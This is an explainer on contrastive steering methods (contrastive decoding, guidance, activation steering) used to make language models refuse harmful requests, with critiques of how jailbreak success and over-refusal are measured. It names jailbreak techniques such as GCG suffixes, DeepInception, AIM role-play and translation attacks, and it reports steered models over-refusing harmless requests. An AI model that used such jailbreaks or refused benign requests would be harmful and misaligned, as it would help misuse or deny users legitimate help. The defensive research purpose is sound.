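# Contrastive steering at inference time as a safety tool, and its side effects

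## What is contrastive steering at inference time?

Contrastive steering is a family of techniques for changing what a trained AI model produces without changing the model itself. They are called inference-time methods because "inference" means running a finished model, as opposed to training it. As the model generates text or an image, extra code compares two versions of one of the model's own signals, one associated with behaviour the developer wants and the other with behaviour the developer wants to avoid. The code multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the signal the model is working with. Researchers have tried this to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, to stop them refusing harmless ones, to make answers more truthful and to keep unwanted content out of generated images.

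### From a prompt to a token

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the computation inside one in terms that most steering research shares. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the same model. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, processes the result:

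x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next x = x′ + MLP(x′)

Both steps add to the vector rather than replace it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and call the numbers the model computes along the way activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random, with a "temperature" setting that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The software adds the new token to the text and runs the computation again.

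A developer can intervene at several points along this route. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the options into input methods, which reword the prompt; internal methods, which edit activations or weights; and output methods, which alter logits or rewrite a draft. Contrastive steering works on activations and logits. The simplest alternative is a safety instruction in the prompt, which needs no special access to the model.

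### One formula, three signals

All forms of contrastive steering share one formula:

steered signal = original signal + α × (wanted signal − unwanted signal)

The strength α sets the size of the push. At zero the model behaves as usual, and a negative value pushes the opposite way, so the same difference can produce more refusals or fewer.

| Form | Signal | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|
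| Contrastive decoding | Logits for the next token | Two models, two prompts or two layers, compared afresh at each token |
| Guidance | Logits, or an image model's denoising prediction | The same model with and without a prompt, or with an opposed prompt, compared afresh at each step |
| Activation steering | Activations, usually in the residual stream | Two sets of example texts, usually compared once in advance |

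An invented example shows the arithmetic of contrastive decoding. Suppose a model responding to a harmful request can open with either "Sure", which has a logit of 2, or "Sorry", which has a logit of 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 73% and 27%. With an added instruction to be careful, the logits are 1 and 2, and with an instruction to be reckless, they are 3 and 0. The difference, careful minus reckless, is −2 for "Sure" and +2 for "Sorry". Adding half of this difference to the original logits (α = 0.5) gives 1 and 2, which raises the probability of "Sorry" to 73%. Adding all of it (α = 1) gives 0 and 3, which raises the probability to 95%. This is equivalent to multiplying each token's original probability by (careful probability ÷ reckless probability) to the power α, then rescaling. If the two instructions produce the same probabilities for every token, steering has no effect.

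Many papers write the formula with fewer terms, because the original signal can also serve as the wanted one. Si and colleagues write contrastive decoding as the model's logits minus a multiple of the reference logits. When that multiple is α/(1 + α), this version ranks the tokens in the same order as the shared formula but gives flatter probabilities.

Guidance is best known from diffusion image generators, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. The model predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without, and the software moves along the difference between the two predictions. To keep something out of the picture, a developer can replace the empty prompt with a description of it, which moves the image away from that description. The same operation works on a language model's logits, where guidance and contrastive decoding differ mostly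 in name.

In activation steering, the difference is a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations. The most common way to compute it, called the difference in means, is to average the activations over one set of examples and subtract the average over a contrasting set. Arditi and colleagues did this with harmful and harmless requests. When they added the resulting vector during generation, chat models began to refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

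Activation steering runs much faster than contrastive decoding because the difference is computed in advance. Si and colleagues timed several methods on Llama 2 7B. An average answer took 8.62 seconds without steering and 19.31 seconds under ROSE, a contrastive-decoding method that penalises tokens that are likely when the model is prompted to misbehave. Contrastive activation addition, which adds a precomputed vector, took 8.00 or 10.77 seconds depending on the vector, mostly because the answers differed in length. Per generated token, the unsteered model and both versions of activation addition took about 27 milliseconds. ROSE took 54, as expected for a method that runs the model twice for every token.

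### How steering differs from safety training

Safety training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its attention and MLP steps. Developers collect examples of good and bad answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the good answers become more likely. This takes data, hardware and time. According to Si and colleagues, a developer who steers the model instead can respond to a newly discovered jailbreak without retraining, test the change on some users first, apply different policies to different customers, and withdraw the change if it goes wrong. Developers can also adjust the strength of steering, which they can't do with a finished round of training.

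The adjustment takes work, however, because the same α can have different effects in different models. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested values on a validation set and, for the same difference-in-means method, chose 1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 4 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The developer also has to choose the layer. A vector built from unrepresentative examples may have little effect.

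Contrastive decoding requires access to the model's logits, and activation steering requires reading and changing its activations during the computation. The company that runs a closed model can do both, but outsiders generally cannot, so published experiments rely heavily on open-weight models, most of them small. Steering is harder to use as a safeguard on open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the steering code. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) therefore assume that the attacker controls the prompt while the defender runs the model.

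Some steering interventions are equivalent to changing the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues proved that erasing a direction from the activations at every step has exactly the same effect as a one-off edit to the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. A developer, or an attacker with access to the weights, can therefore make some interventions permanent.

### What the measurements capture

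Steering research relies on a few measures. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal, which is the refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, often after a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals).

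The easiest way to count refusals is to search the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues note that this doesn't check whether the text is coherent or contains anything harmful, so they added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Phrase matching also misses refusals worded in unexpected ways. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a language model judge classified 46.3% of 28,400 answers to benign requests as refusals, while phrase matching classified 34.4% as refusals.

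The gap can be far larger for attack success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a judge also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. They read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which explains much of the difference.

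The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try, but after 100 tries each, the stricter judge found a harmful answer to half of them, and an informal check by hand found one for 42%. Many steering studies, including that of Arditi and colleagues, score one greedy answer per request, so they don't measure what happens when a user asks again.

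Strong steering can break a model's language altogether, a problem that ordinary jailbreak research meets less often. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona and gave it 313 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, which by a keyword standard is a near-total loss of safety. Yet only 42.2% of the answers actually got around the refusal, while 56.2% were degenerate. StrongREJECT, a widely used scorer of harmful answers, gave 7%, which on its own would suggest a largely safe model. It is reasonable to give a low harm score to text too garbled to help a criminal, but the score doesn't show that the model has stopped working.

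Judges can also err in the other direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that strong interventions produced incoherent text which a safety classifier labelled unsafe. They count a jailbreak only when the answer is both unsafe and coherent, and they check the result with a second judge. That seems the right minimum for any steering experiment, and some published figures are hard to interpret without it. Si and colleagues count every non-refusal as a successful attack, and one activation-editing method in their study gives Llama 3 8B an attack success rate of 99%. The same intervention lowers the model's score for ordinary conversation from 7.5 out of 10 to 1.0, so much of that 99% is probably incoherent text.

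Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. The best one breaks each harmful request into sub-questions, and it matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set of answers. On a harder set without refusals, a judge that gives a single overall verdict was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it labeled successful were not. Both sets came from unsteered models, so these figures may not apply to the broken text that steering can produce.

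Researchers commonly measure fluency with perplexity, which is how improbable a text is, token by token, according to a language model. Predictable text has low perplexity, and that can include one word repeated over and over. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) therefore combines a perplexity limit with separate checks for repetition and for answers under five tokens. Goyal and Daumé note that a bare refusal such as "I cannot answer" can also get a misleadingly good fluency score, so they measure fluency only on neutral questions.

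The alternative is to have a language model rate coherence from 0 to 100. *ORBIT* (2026) used two judges from different companies, and their ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.86. But it instructed the judges to consider grammar, consistency and relevance, and to ignore whether the answer was true. Coherence scores don't track helpfulness either. The examples in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) include plain refusals that scored above 50.

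Ability benchmarks are meant to detect damage outside the behaviour being steered. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K of school-level mathematics problems that the model works through in writing. Scores can stay steady even when steering does serious damage. When Si and colleagues added a steering vector aimed at sycophancy to Mistral 7B, MMLU accuracy stayed at 0.556 while the rating for open-ended conversation on MT-Bench fell from 8.18 to 1.74. On three of their four models, MMLU accuracy matched the unsteered score to three decimals under both vectors they tried, which suggests that steering hardly affected the multiple-choice scoring. A score that is already zero also cannot drop. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, Gemma 2B scored zero on GSM8K before any steering, mostly because it ignored the required answer format, so its unchanged score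 afterwards is weak evidence that steering did no damage.

### Three separate claims

Goyal and Daumé also distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse when reading steering papers. Efficacy means that steering changed the target behaviour. Specificity means that it changed nothing else, including unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, and behaviour close to the target, such as refusing real threats when the aim was to reduce over-refusal. Robustness means that the results hold when someone attacks the model.

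An experiment by Goyal and Daumé shows that steering can have little measured effect on safety in ordinary use but still make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with a difference in means to make it less cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous. Compliance with those questions rose from 84% to 92%, while the share of harmful requests handled safely fell from 97% to 93%, which was not a statistically significant change. When they put jailbreak text before the same harmful requests, the model handled 55% safely without steering and 27% with it. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two had at least partly examined behaviour close to the target, and none had tested whether that behaviour survived an attack.

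## How does contrastive decoding make a language model safer?

A jailbreak can make "Sure" the most likely first word of a reply, but words that would begin a refusal usually keep some probability, and contrastive decoding can make one of them the most likely again. The methods differ mainly in where they get the logits that favor unsafe answers and in how much of the answer they steer.

### Experts and anti-experts

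In *DEXPERTS* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues tried to stop language models from continuing ordinary text with abuse. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the "anti-expert", on about 160,000 online comments that human raters had marked as toxic, and another, the "expert", on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic. While an unmodified base model writes, all three models compute logits for the next token, and the software adds α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits) to the base model's logits.

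Both fine-tuned models learn to write like people in comment sections. The subtraction mostly cancels this shared style and leaves largely the difference between toxic and non-toxic comments.

The experiments support this explanation. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 short continuations of each. For 52.0% of the prompts, an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation toxic. Using the non-toxic expert alone, without contrast, lowered this share only to 46.4%. Subtracting the anti-expert from the base model, without an expert, lowered it to 19.1% but raised the text's perplexity from 25 to 52. Using both the expert and the anti-expert, with α = 2, lowered the share to 12.8% and gave a perplexity of 32.

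Human raters saw a smaller improvement. When they compared pairs of continuations, they judged the steered one less toxic 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. The classifier test uses the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the raters saw only one from each model, and most single continuations of a harmless prompt are inoffensive.

The experts can be much smaller than the model they steer, and they need little data. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning were enough to match the best earlier method. The same GPT-2 experts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but the share of prompts with a toxic continuation still fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

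### Reversing the system prompt

Avoiding abusive language is a different task from refusing a dangerous request, which a model can fulfil in perfectly polite words. Chat models also offer an easier source of unwanted logits, because they follow instructions. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, therefore use one model in both roles. They run it once with a safe system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) and once with a reversed prompt. The safe prompt asks for helpful, respectful and honest answers without harmful content. The reversed one describes a dishonest assistant that has to answer every question and ignore moral and legal limits. ROSE then computes:

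steered logits = logits under the safe prompt − α × logits under the reversed prompt

Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the model has three candidates for its first word. With α = 0.5, invented logits give the following result:

| Token | Safe prompt | Reversed prompt | Steered logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 57% | 20% |
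| Sorry | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 35% | 68% |
| The | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8% | 12% |

"Sorry" wins because the reversed prompt makes it much less likely. The safe prompt alone still favoured "Sure".

### Why decoding needs a plausibility cut-off

A real vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, almost all of them wrong at any given point. Suppose the example also included one of these, such as a fragment of computer code, with a logit of −2 under the safe prompt and −10 under the reversed one. Its probability under the safe prompt would be about 0.4%. But its steered logit would be −2 − 0.5 × (−10) = 3.0, the highest of the four, and its probability would rise to 59%. The subtraction raises the logit of any token that the reversed prompt makes very unlikely, whether or not the token makes sense.

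A plausibility cut-off fixes this by removing unlikely tokens before the software applies the contrast. Liu and colleagues keep only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities under the base model add up to at least 90%. In the example, "Sure" and "Sorry" have a combined probability of about 92%, so the software would discard "The" and the code fragment. "Sorry" would then be the most likely token, at 78%.

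A cut-off also limits what steering can do. If a jailbreak raises "Sure" to 95%, a 90% cut-off leaves "Sure" as the only candidate, and no value of α can produce a refusal at that step. A looser cut-off would keep "Sorry" available but let in more implausible tokens.

The pseudocode for ROSE has no cut-off and picks the token with the highest steered logit from the whole vocabulary, so a moderate α is the main protection against nonsense. Zhong and colleagues chose 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions. Results got worse at 1.1, which they attribute to disturbed logits for normal tokens.

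### How much ROSE adds to a safety prompt

Zhong and colleagues report their largest gain, 13.98 percentage points, on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions. ChatGPT judged 60.3% of Alpaca 13B's answers harmless with ordinary decoding and 74.3% with ROSE. On DangerousQA, a smaller set, the same model's share of harmless answers rose from 71.5% to 85.0%.

Both sides of these comparisons use the safe system prompt, which improves safety more than the contrast does. Alpaca 7B gave harmless answers to 25% of the DangerousQA questions with no system prompt, 69% with the safe prompt and 76.5% with ROSE. For a developer who has not yet written a safety prompt, writing one is the better first step, since using the prompt alone also avoids running the model twice.

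Gains on multiple-choice safety tests were smaller. On SafetyBench they averaged about one point. On CValues, a Chinese test of responsible behaviour, they ranged from 3.85 points for Chinese-Alpaca 7B to 0.06 for Qwen-chat 7B, which had already scored 89%. Prior safety training doesn't always remove the benefit, though. Llama 2 7B chat gained 3.74 points on the same test.

The reversed prompt may not have to describe bad behaviour. Zhong and colleagues also tried a nonsense prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler, and tried subtracting the logits of the model with no system prompt (the "empty prompt"), which is essentially guidance. Alpaca 7B scored 68.8% on CValues with ordinary decoding, 71.4% with the empty prompt, 71.7% with the juggler prompt and 72.5% with the reversed prompt. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from strengthening the safe prompt's influence, not from penalising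 anything specifically harmful. However, the empty prompt lowered the English SafetyBench score from 60.2% to 55.1%.

ROSE did not visibly damage general ability. MMLU scores rose by 0.2 points for Alpaca 7B and 0.1 for Vicuna 7B. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to everyday instructions, Alpaca's win rate rose from 37.3% to 43.2% and Vicuna's from 48.2% to 52.8%. The AlpacaEval result is stronger evidence because serious damage may not show up in MMLU scores.

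The evaluation leaves out over-refusal. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Zhong and colleagues list both sets in their data but report results only for the unsafe prompts, where Alpaca 7B improved from 76.5% to 88.0%. This matters because ROSE pushes the model toward refusal whenever the safe prompt makes refusal more likely than the reversed prompt does. That could happen with a question about how to kill a frozen computer program as well as with one about killing a person.

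### Optimising the two prompts

If the method depends on the contrast between two prompts, better prompts should improve it. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the handwritten prompts with soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that the model receives in place of a prompt's words. The vectors need not correspond to actual words, so an optimisation procedure can adjust them freely while the model's weights stay fixed.

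To train the safeguarding and adversarial prompts, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions. They collected three replies to each from a model without safety training and labelled every reply as a refusal or an acceptance. They then adjusted the safeguarding prompt to make refusals of unsafe instructions more likely and acceptances less likely, and adjusted the adversarial prompt to do the opposite. Both prompts are also trained on normal replies to the safe instructions, which should discourage mistaken refusals. Training takes less than three minutes per model. During generation, half the value of each token's adversarial logit is subtracted from its safeguarding logit.

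Across seven models and five sets of harmful questions, the average share of harmless answers rose from 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92.4%. Using handwritten opposite prompts, as in ROSE, raised it to 84.4%, and subtracting the unprompted model's logits raised it to 85.4%. Most of the improvement came from models with little safety training. An uncensored Llama 2 7B rose from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Mistral 7B Instruct rose from 92.4% to 97.2%.

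Zhao and colleagues also tested each prompt without the other. For an uncensored Llama 3 8B on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the full method produced 98% harmless answers. Contrasting the safeguarding prompt with the unprompted model did almost as well, at 97%. Subtracting the adversarial logits from the unprompted model's produced only 23%, far below the 80% from an ordinary safety prompt without contrast. Penalising harmful tokens evidently isn't enough if the remaining logits give little weight to refusals. The adversarial prompt did help the uncensored Llama 2, raising its HarmfulQA score from 68% to 95%.

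The method also helped against two well-known jailbreaks. The share of harmless answers from Mistral 7B rose from 21% to 75% under a role-play prompt called AIM, and from 44% to 96% under a prompt that forbids the usual phrases of refusal. There is less evidence on side effects. On 100 AlpacaEval instructions, win rates against an older OpenAI model stayed within one percentage point for two models and fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco 7B. These instructions are ordinary requests, so the results reveal little about how the method affects answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

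### Steering only the first words

Steering every token roughly doubles the computation and can distort any part of the answer. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) steer only the first two tokens. They had examined Vicuna 7B under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. "Sure" was by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin refusals, were still among the most likely tokens.

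SafeDecoding needs a second model, an expert at refusing. To make one, Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, had the original model answer each twice, and used GPT-4 to select the answers that clearly refused. This gives at most 72 examples, and fine-tuning on them takes less than a minute. They avoided public datasets because training on answers the model didn't write changes how it begins its own. The expert and the original would then share few likely first tokens, and the method could choose a token that made no sense.

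When a request arrives, SafeDecoding works as follows:

1. The original model and the expert each compute probabilities for the next token.
2. The software takes the top k tokens from each model and raises k until the two lists have at least five tokens in common. Only these shared tokens remain as candidates.
3. Each candidate receives the score p + α(p′ − p), where p is its probability under the original model, p′ is its probability under the expert, and α is 3.
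4. The software picks the candidate with the highest score. After two tokens it stops using the expert, and the original model finishes the answer.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 5%, while the expert gives them 10% and 80%. "Sure" scores 0.90 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.90) = −1.5, and "Sorry" scores 0.05 + 3 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 2.3. A negative number isn't a valid probability, but that doesn't matter for greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest score, here "Sorry".

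SafeDecoding uses the list of shared tokens as its plausibility cut-off. This list can still include a refusal when "Sure" has almost all the probability, because SafeDecoding keeps extending the lists it compares until they share five tokens. A fixed 90% cut-off would remove the refusal in that case.

Xu and colleagues give three reasons for stopping after two tokens. Steering the whole answer could make the model too cautious with ordinary users, and it would take more computing time. It also seemed unnecessary, because the research that introduced GCG had found that forcing a model to begin with an agreeable phrase is usually enough to make it produce the harmful content. Changing the opening should therefore often prevent the harm. With steering limited to two tokens, generation took only 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

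On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 4% for GCG and from 100% to 0% for DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction. On Llama 2 7B, which was already harder to attack, GCG's success rate fell from 32% to 0%. MT-Bench ratings fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. The expert used alone in place of Vicuna scored only 3.46, largely because it refused harmless requests.

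These attack figures come from phrase matching, which is especially unreliable for a method that controls only the opening of a response. In 31 of 250 responses, about one in eight, the model first refused and then complied, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. They also had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 to 5. On Vicuna, the ratings were consistent with the phrase counts, with DeepInception's falling from 3.62 to 1.08. On another model, Guanaco 7B, DeepInception's success rate fell from 100% to 2%, but its harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54, as one would expect if some responses apologised and then helped anyway.

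The method did worst on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 7B without safety training. The DeepInception attack still succeeded every time, and the harm rating rose from 3.04 to 3.60. After the two steered tokens, the original model generates the rest of the response without steering, and Dolphin is unlikely to continue a refusal.

The two-token limit also relies on the model answering immediately, but many current models write out their reasoning first. Unless the developer moved the intervention to the start of the final answer, SafeDecoding would steer the first two tokens of the reasoning rather than the answer. The study did not test this case with any of its five models.

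### Steering only when a guard model objects

Another way to limit the damage is to leave harmless answers alone. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first measured the damage without this limit. It subtracted α times the logits of an uncensored version of Qwen2.5 7B, which also had an unsafe system prompt, from the logits of the original model. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. But for responses that had needed no correction, the rate at which a judge preferred them to GPT-4o's answers fell from 64.5% to almost zero.

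Much of this collapse probably comes from the arithmetic. On a harmless request, two versions of the same model produce similar logits. Subtracting one set from the other removes most of the information about which word should come next, so the choice depends on small, often meaningless differences. In the three-part formula that Liu and colleagues used, the base logits remain when the two experts agree. An α of 1 in the subtraction formula is equivalent to unlimited strength in the three-part formula, while ROSE's 0.5 is equivalent to a strength of 1. The same value can therefore be moderate in one paper and extreme in another.

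CARE applies the contrast only after a guard model, a separate classifier of harmful content, has flagged the text. The software keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden from the user, and the guard checks the answer every 20 tokens. If the guard flags a problem, the software deletes the hidden tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and generates a replacement with contrastive decoding, making up to five attempts. With α = 1, the harmful share fell to 4.57% and the quality score was 49.63%. Applying the contrast only to flagged passages made the model safer than constant steering did and kept most of its quality.

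Some of the benefit comes from having a second try. When CARE deleted flagged text and generated again without contrast, 10.06% of responses were harmful and the quality score was 58.34%. Using contrastive decoding for the retry cut the harmful share by more than half, but a plain-language alternative did slightly better. Hu and colleagues had the model write a short criticism of its own draft, beginning with an apology, and continue from there. This gave 4.53% harmful responses and a quality score of 55.95%. On this evidence, CARE's main advantage comes from choosing when to intervene, and contrastive decoding is one of several workable ways to make the correction.

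The guard also makes users wait, for an average of 58 tokens with CARE's contrastive version. Checking only until the guard first flagged harmful text, then steering the rest of the answer, reduced the wait to 40 tokens and the harmful share to 3.54%, but quality dropped to 45.41%. The system also can't correct harmful text that the guard doesn't detect.

Two decoding defences look for warning signs in the model itself. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) observes that a model still carries safety-related signals while producing a jailbroken answer, and uses them to detect the problem early. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks changes in the model's activations as it writes, to avoid the data, computing and deployment work that training separate safety models requires. Both emphasise detection, whereas the earlier methods steered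 every answer in the same way.

### Results on newer models

The first results come from old, small models. Liu and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-2, Xu and colleagues with 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and Zhong and colleagues with models of at most 20 billion parameters. Two groups have since tested ROSE on somewhat newer models.

Si and colleagues ran it on four models, including the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They also tested DoLa, a method that contrasts the model's later layers with its earlier ones to improve truthfulness. They conclude that such methods modestly improve safety and truthfulness, usually with minimal effect on usefulness and robustness.

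Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report the over-refusal rates missing from ROSE's original evaluation. They tested ROSE and Self-CD, which compares a model's logits with and without an emphasis on safety, against seven kinds of jailbreak. In each cell below, the first figure is the average share of attacks blocked, and the second is the average refusal rate on two sets of harmless requests.

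| Model | No defence | ROSE | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% / 5.6% | 79.9% / 9.5% | 55.0% / 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% / 5.0% | 45.0% / 3.0% | 37.6% / 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% / 13.7% | 50.9% / 18.3% | 31.6% / 14.8% |

ROSE more than doubled the share of attacks blocked on Llama but hardly helped Qwen. Where it helped most, over-refusal rose by four or five points, a real drawback but a small one compared with the gain in safety on Llama. Self-CD gave Llama moderate protection and Gemma almost none, and it left Qwen slightly worse off.

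Dang and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, which blocked 97.0% of the attacks on Llama, so they had less reason to find the best settings for ROSE. They also left testing against attackers who adapt to a defence for future work. Still, the gap between ROSE and AdaSteer, the best activation-steering method in their comparison, is hard to attribute to settings alone. AdaSteer blocked 91.9% of attacks on Llama, 91.7% on Qwen and 85.9% on Gemma.

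Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024 and are far weaker than the models that leading companies now offer. Some later models block most of these attacks without any added defence. Llama 3.2 3B blocked 95.0% and Qwen3.5 9B blocked 94.6%, although Gemma 3 4B blocked only 42.7%. Dang and colleagues did not run ROSE on these three models, and it could have raised the first two scores by at most about five points. Those two scores may partly reflect safety training against similar prompts, since the seven attacks were already well known.

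## How does guidance keep unsafe content out of text and images?

Developers of image generators adopted guidance to make pictures match their prompts more closely. Guidance works by exaggerating the difference a prompt makes to a model's predictions. It strengthens the effect of harmful and harmless prompts alike, so using it for safety means changing what it steers the output towards or away from.

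### Deriving guidance from Bayes' rule

Suppose a model gives the probability of an output both with a prompt and without one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular output came from that prompt:

P(prompt | output) = P(output | prompt) × P(prompt) ÷ P(output)

For a fixed prompt, P(prompt) is the same for every output. The ratio P(output | prompt) ÷ P(output) therefore works as a classifier. It is high for outputs that the prompt makes much more likely. Early guidance methods for images trained a separate classifier for this job. As *Generative Models* (2026) recounts, Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans removed the need for one in 2022, and their version is known as classifier-free guidance. It multiplies the model's normal probability by the implicit classifier raised to the power α:

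guided probability ∝ P(output | prompt) × [P(output | prompt) ÷ P(output)]^α

Taking logarithms turns this into the shared formula of contrastive steering:

log guided probability = log P(output | prompt) + α × [log P(output | prompt) − log P(output)] + a constant

Most papers report a "guidance scale" equal to 1 + α, which is the exponent on the classifier when the calculation starts from the unprompted probability. A scale of 1 therefore means no steering.

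In an invented example, a system prompt asks for enthusiasm, and the reply can begin only with "Oh" or "The". "Oh" has a probability of 20% with the instruction and 5% without it, so the classifier's ratio is 4. The ratio for "The" is 80 ÷ 95, or 0.84. The probability of "Oh" rises to 54% with α = 1 and to 85% with α = 2.

A negative prompt is a description of unwanted content that replaces the empty prompt. It changes P(output) in the formula to P(output | negative prompt) and leaves the rest the same. The reversed system prompt in ROSE is a negative prompt in this sense.

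To prepare an image model for guidance, developers remove the text from a random share of the training examples so that one network learns to predict both with and without a prompt. Language models can already continue text from almost any starting point, so the software can leave the prompt out without this preparation.

### Holding a chatbot to its instructions

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models. Its chatbot experiment used 25 system prompts, such as an instruction to write a sad response, and 46 user questions. The model's default system prompt served as the negative prompt. People cast 611 votes comparing answers with and without guidance. At α = 2, they preferred the guided answer 75% of the time for following the system prompt, and the two answers were about equally relevant to the user's question.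 At α = 3 and above, relevance began to decline.

That experiment tested style, and Sanchez and colleagues say they didn't test guidance against attacks. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a safety test when they studied how reliably models obey system prompts. They took 14 system prompts based on real ones from public chatbot collections and wrote 239 user messages, some of which conflicted with the instructions. Another 504 test cases filled the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, to draw the model away from its assigned job. GPT-4o judged whether each answer obeyed the instructions and agreed with the researchers' labels 94% of the time. The researchers also used three existing tests, which cover formatting instructions, attempts to get past a password, and rules for games and security tasks.

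Mu and colleagues created the contrast by removing the system prompt, except in one version of the rules test, where they removed only its detailed rules. They also applied a plausibility cut-off that discarded any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. The table shows the percentage of cases passed by Llama 3.1 8B and by a version they had fine-tuned to follow system prompts, with and without guidance at α = 0.7.

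| Test | Original | Original, guided | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten messages | 51.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Formatting instructions | 66.6 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| Password attacks | 55.4 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| Rules | 62.3 | 61.1 or 63.2 | 85.3 | 84.9 or 85.7 |

Guidance clearly helped the original model ignore distractions and follow formatting instructions. The gains on handwritten messages and password attacks were small enough that chance could explain them. On the rules test, the result depended on which text the researchers removed for the contrast, and neither choice changed the score much.

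Fine-tuning improved every score more than guidance did, and adding guidance to the fine-tuned model helped little. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance may amplify the model's existing mechanisms for obeying system prompts. That would fit these results, since a model that already follows the prompt closely has less to gain. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, passed 83.3% of the handwritten cases without guidance, well above either Llama model.

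Developers who lack the data or hardware for fine-tuning can still use guidance to make a model follow its system prompt more closely. This improves safety only if the prompt contains good safety instructions. Guidance would also increase the influence of a careless or malicious prompt.

### What happens in a denoising step

Developers train an image generator by adding known amounts of random noise to real pictures. The network receives a noisy picture, its caption and the step number, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture from pure noise, the software applies the shared formula to the network's two predictions at every step, often for 50 steps:

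guided noise = noise with prompt + α × (noise with prompt − noise without prompt)

It then subtracts a fraction of the guided noise, which leaves a slightly cleaner picture for the next step.

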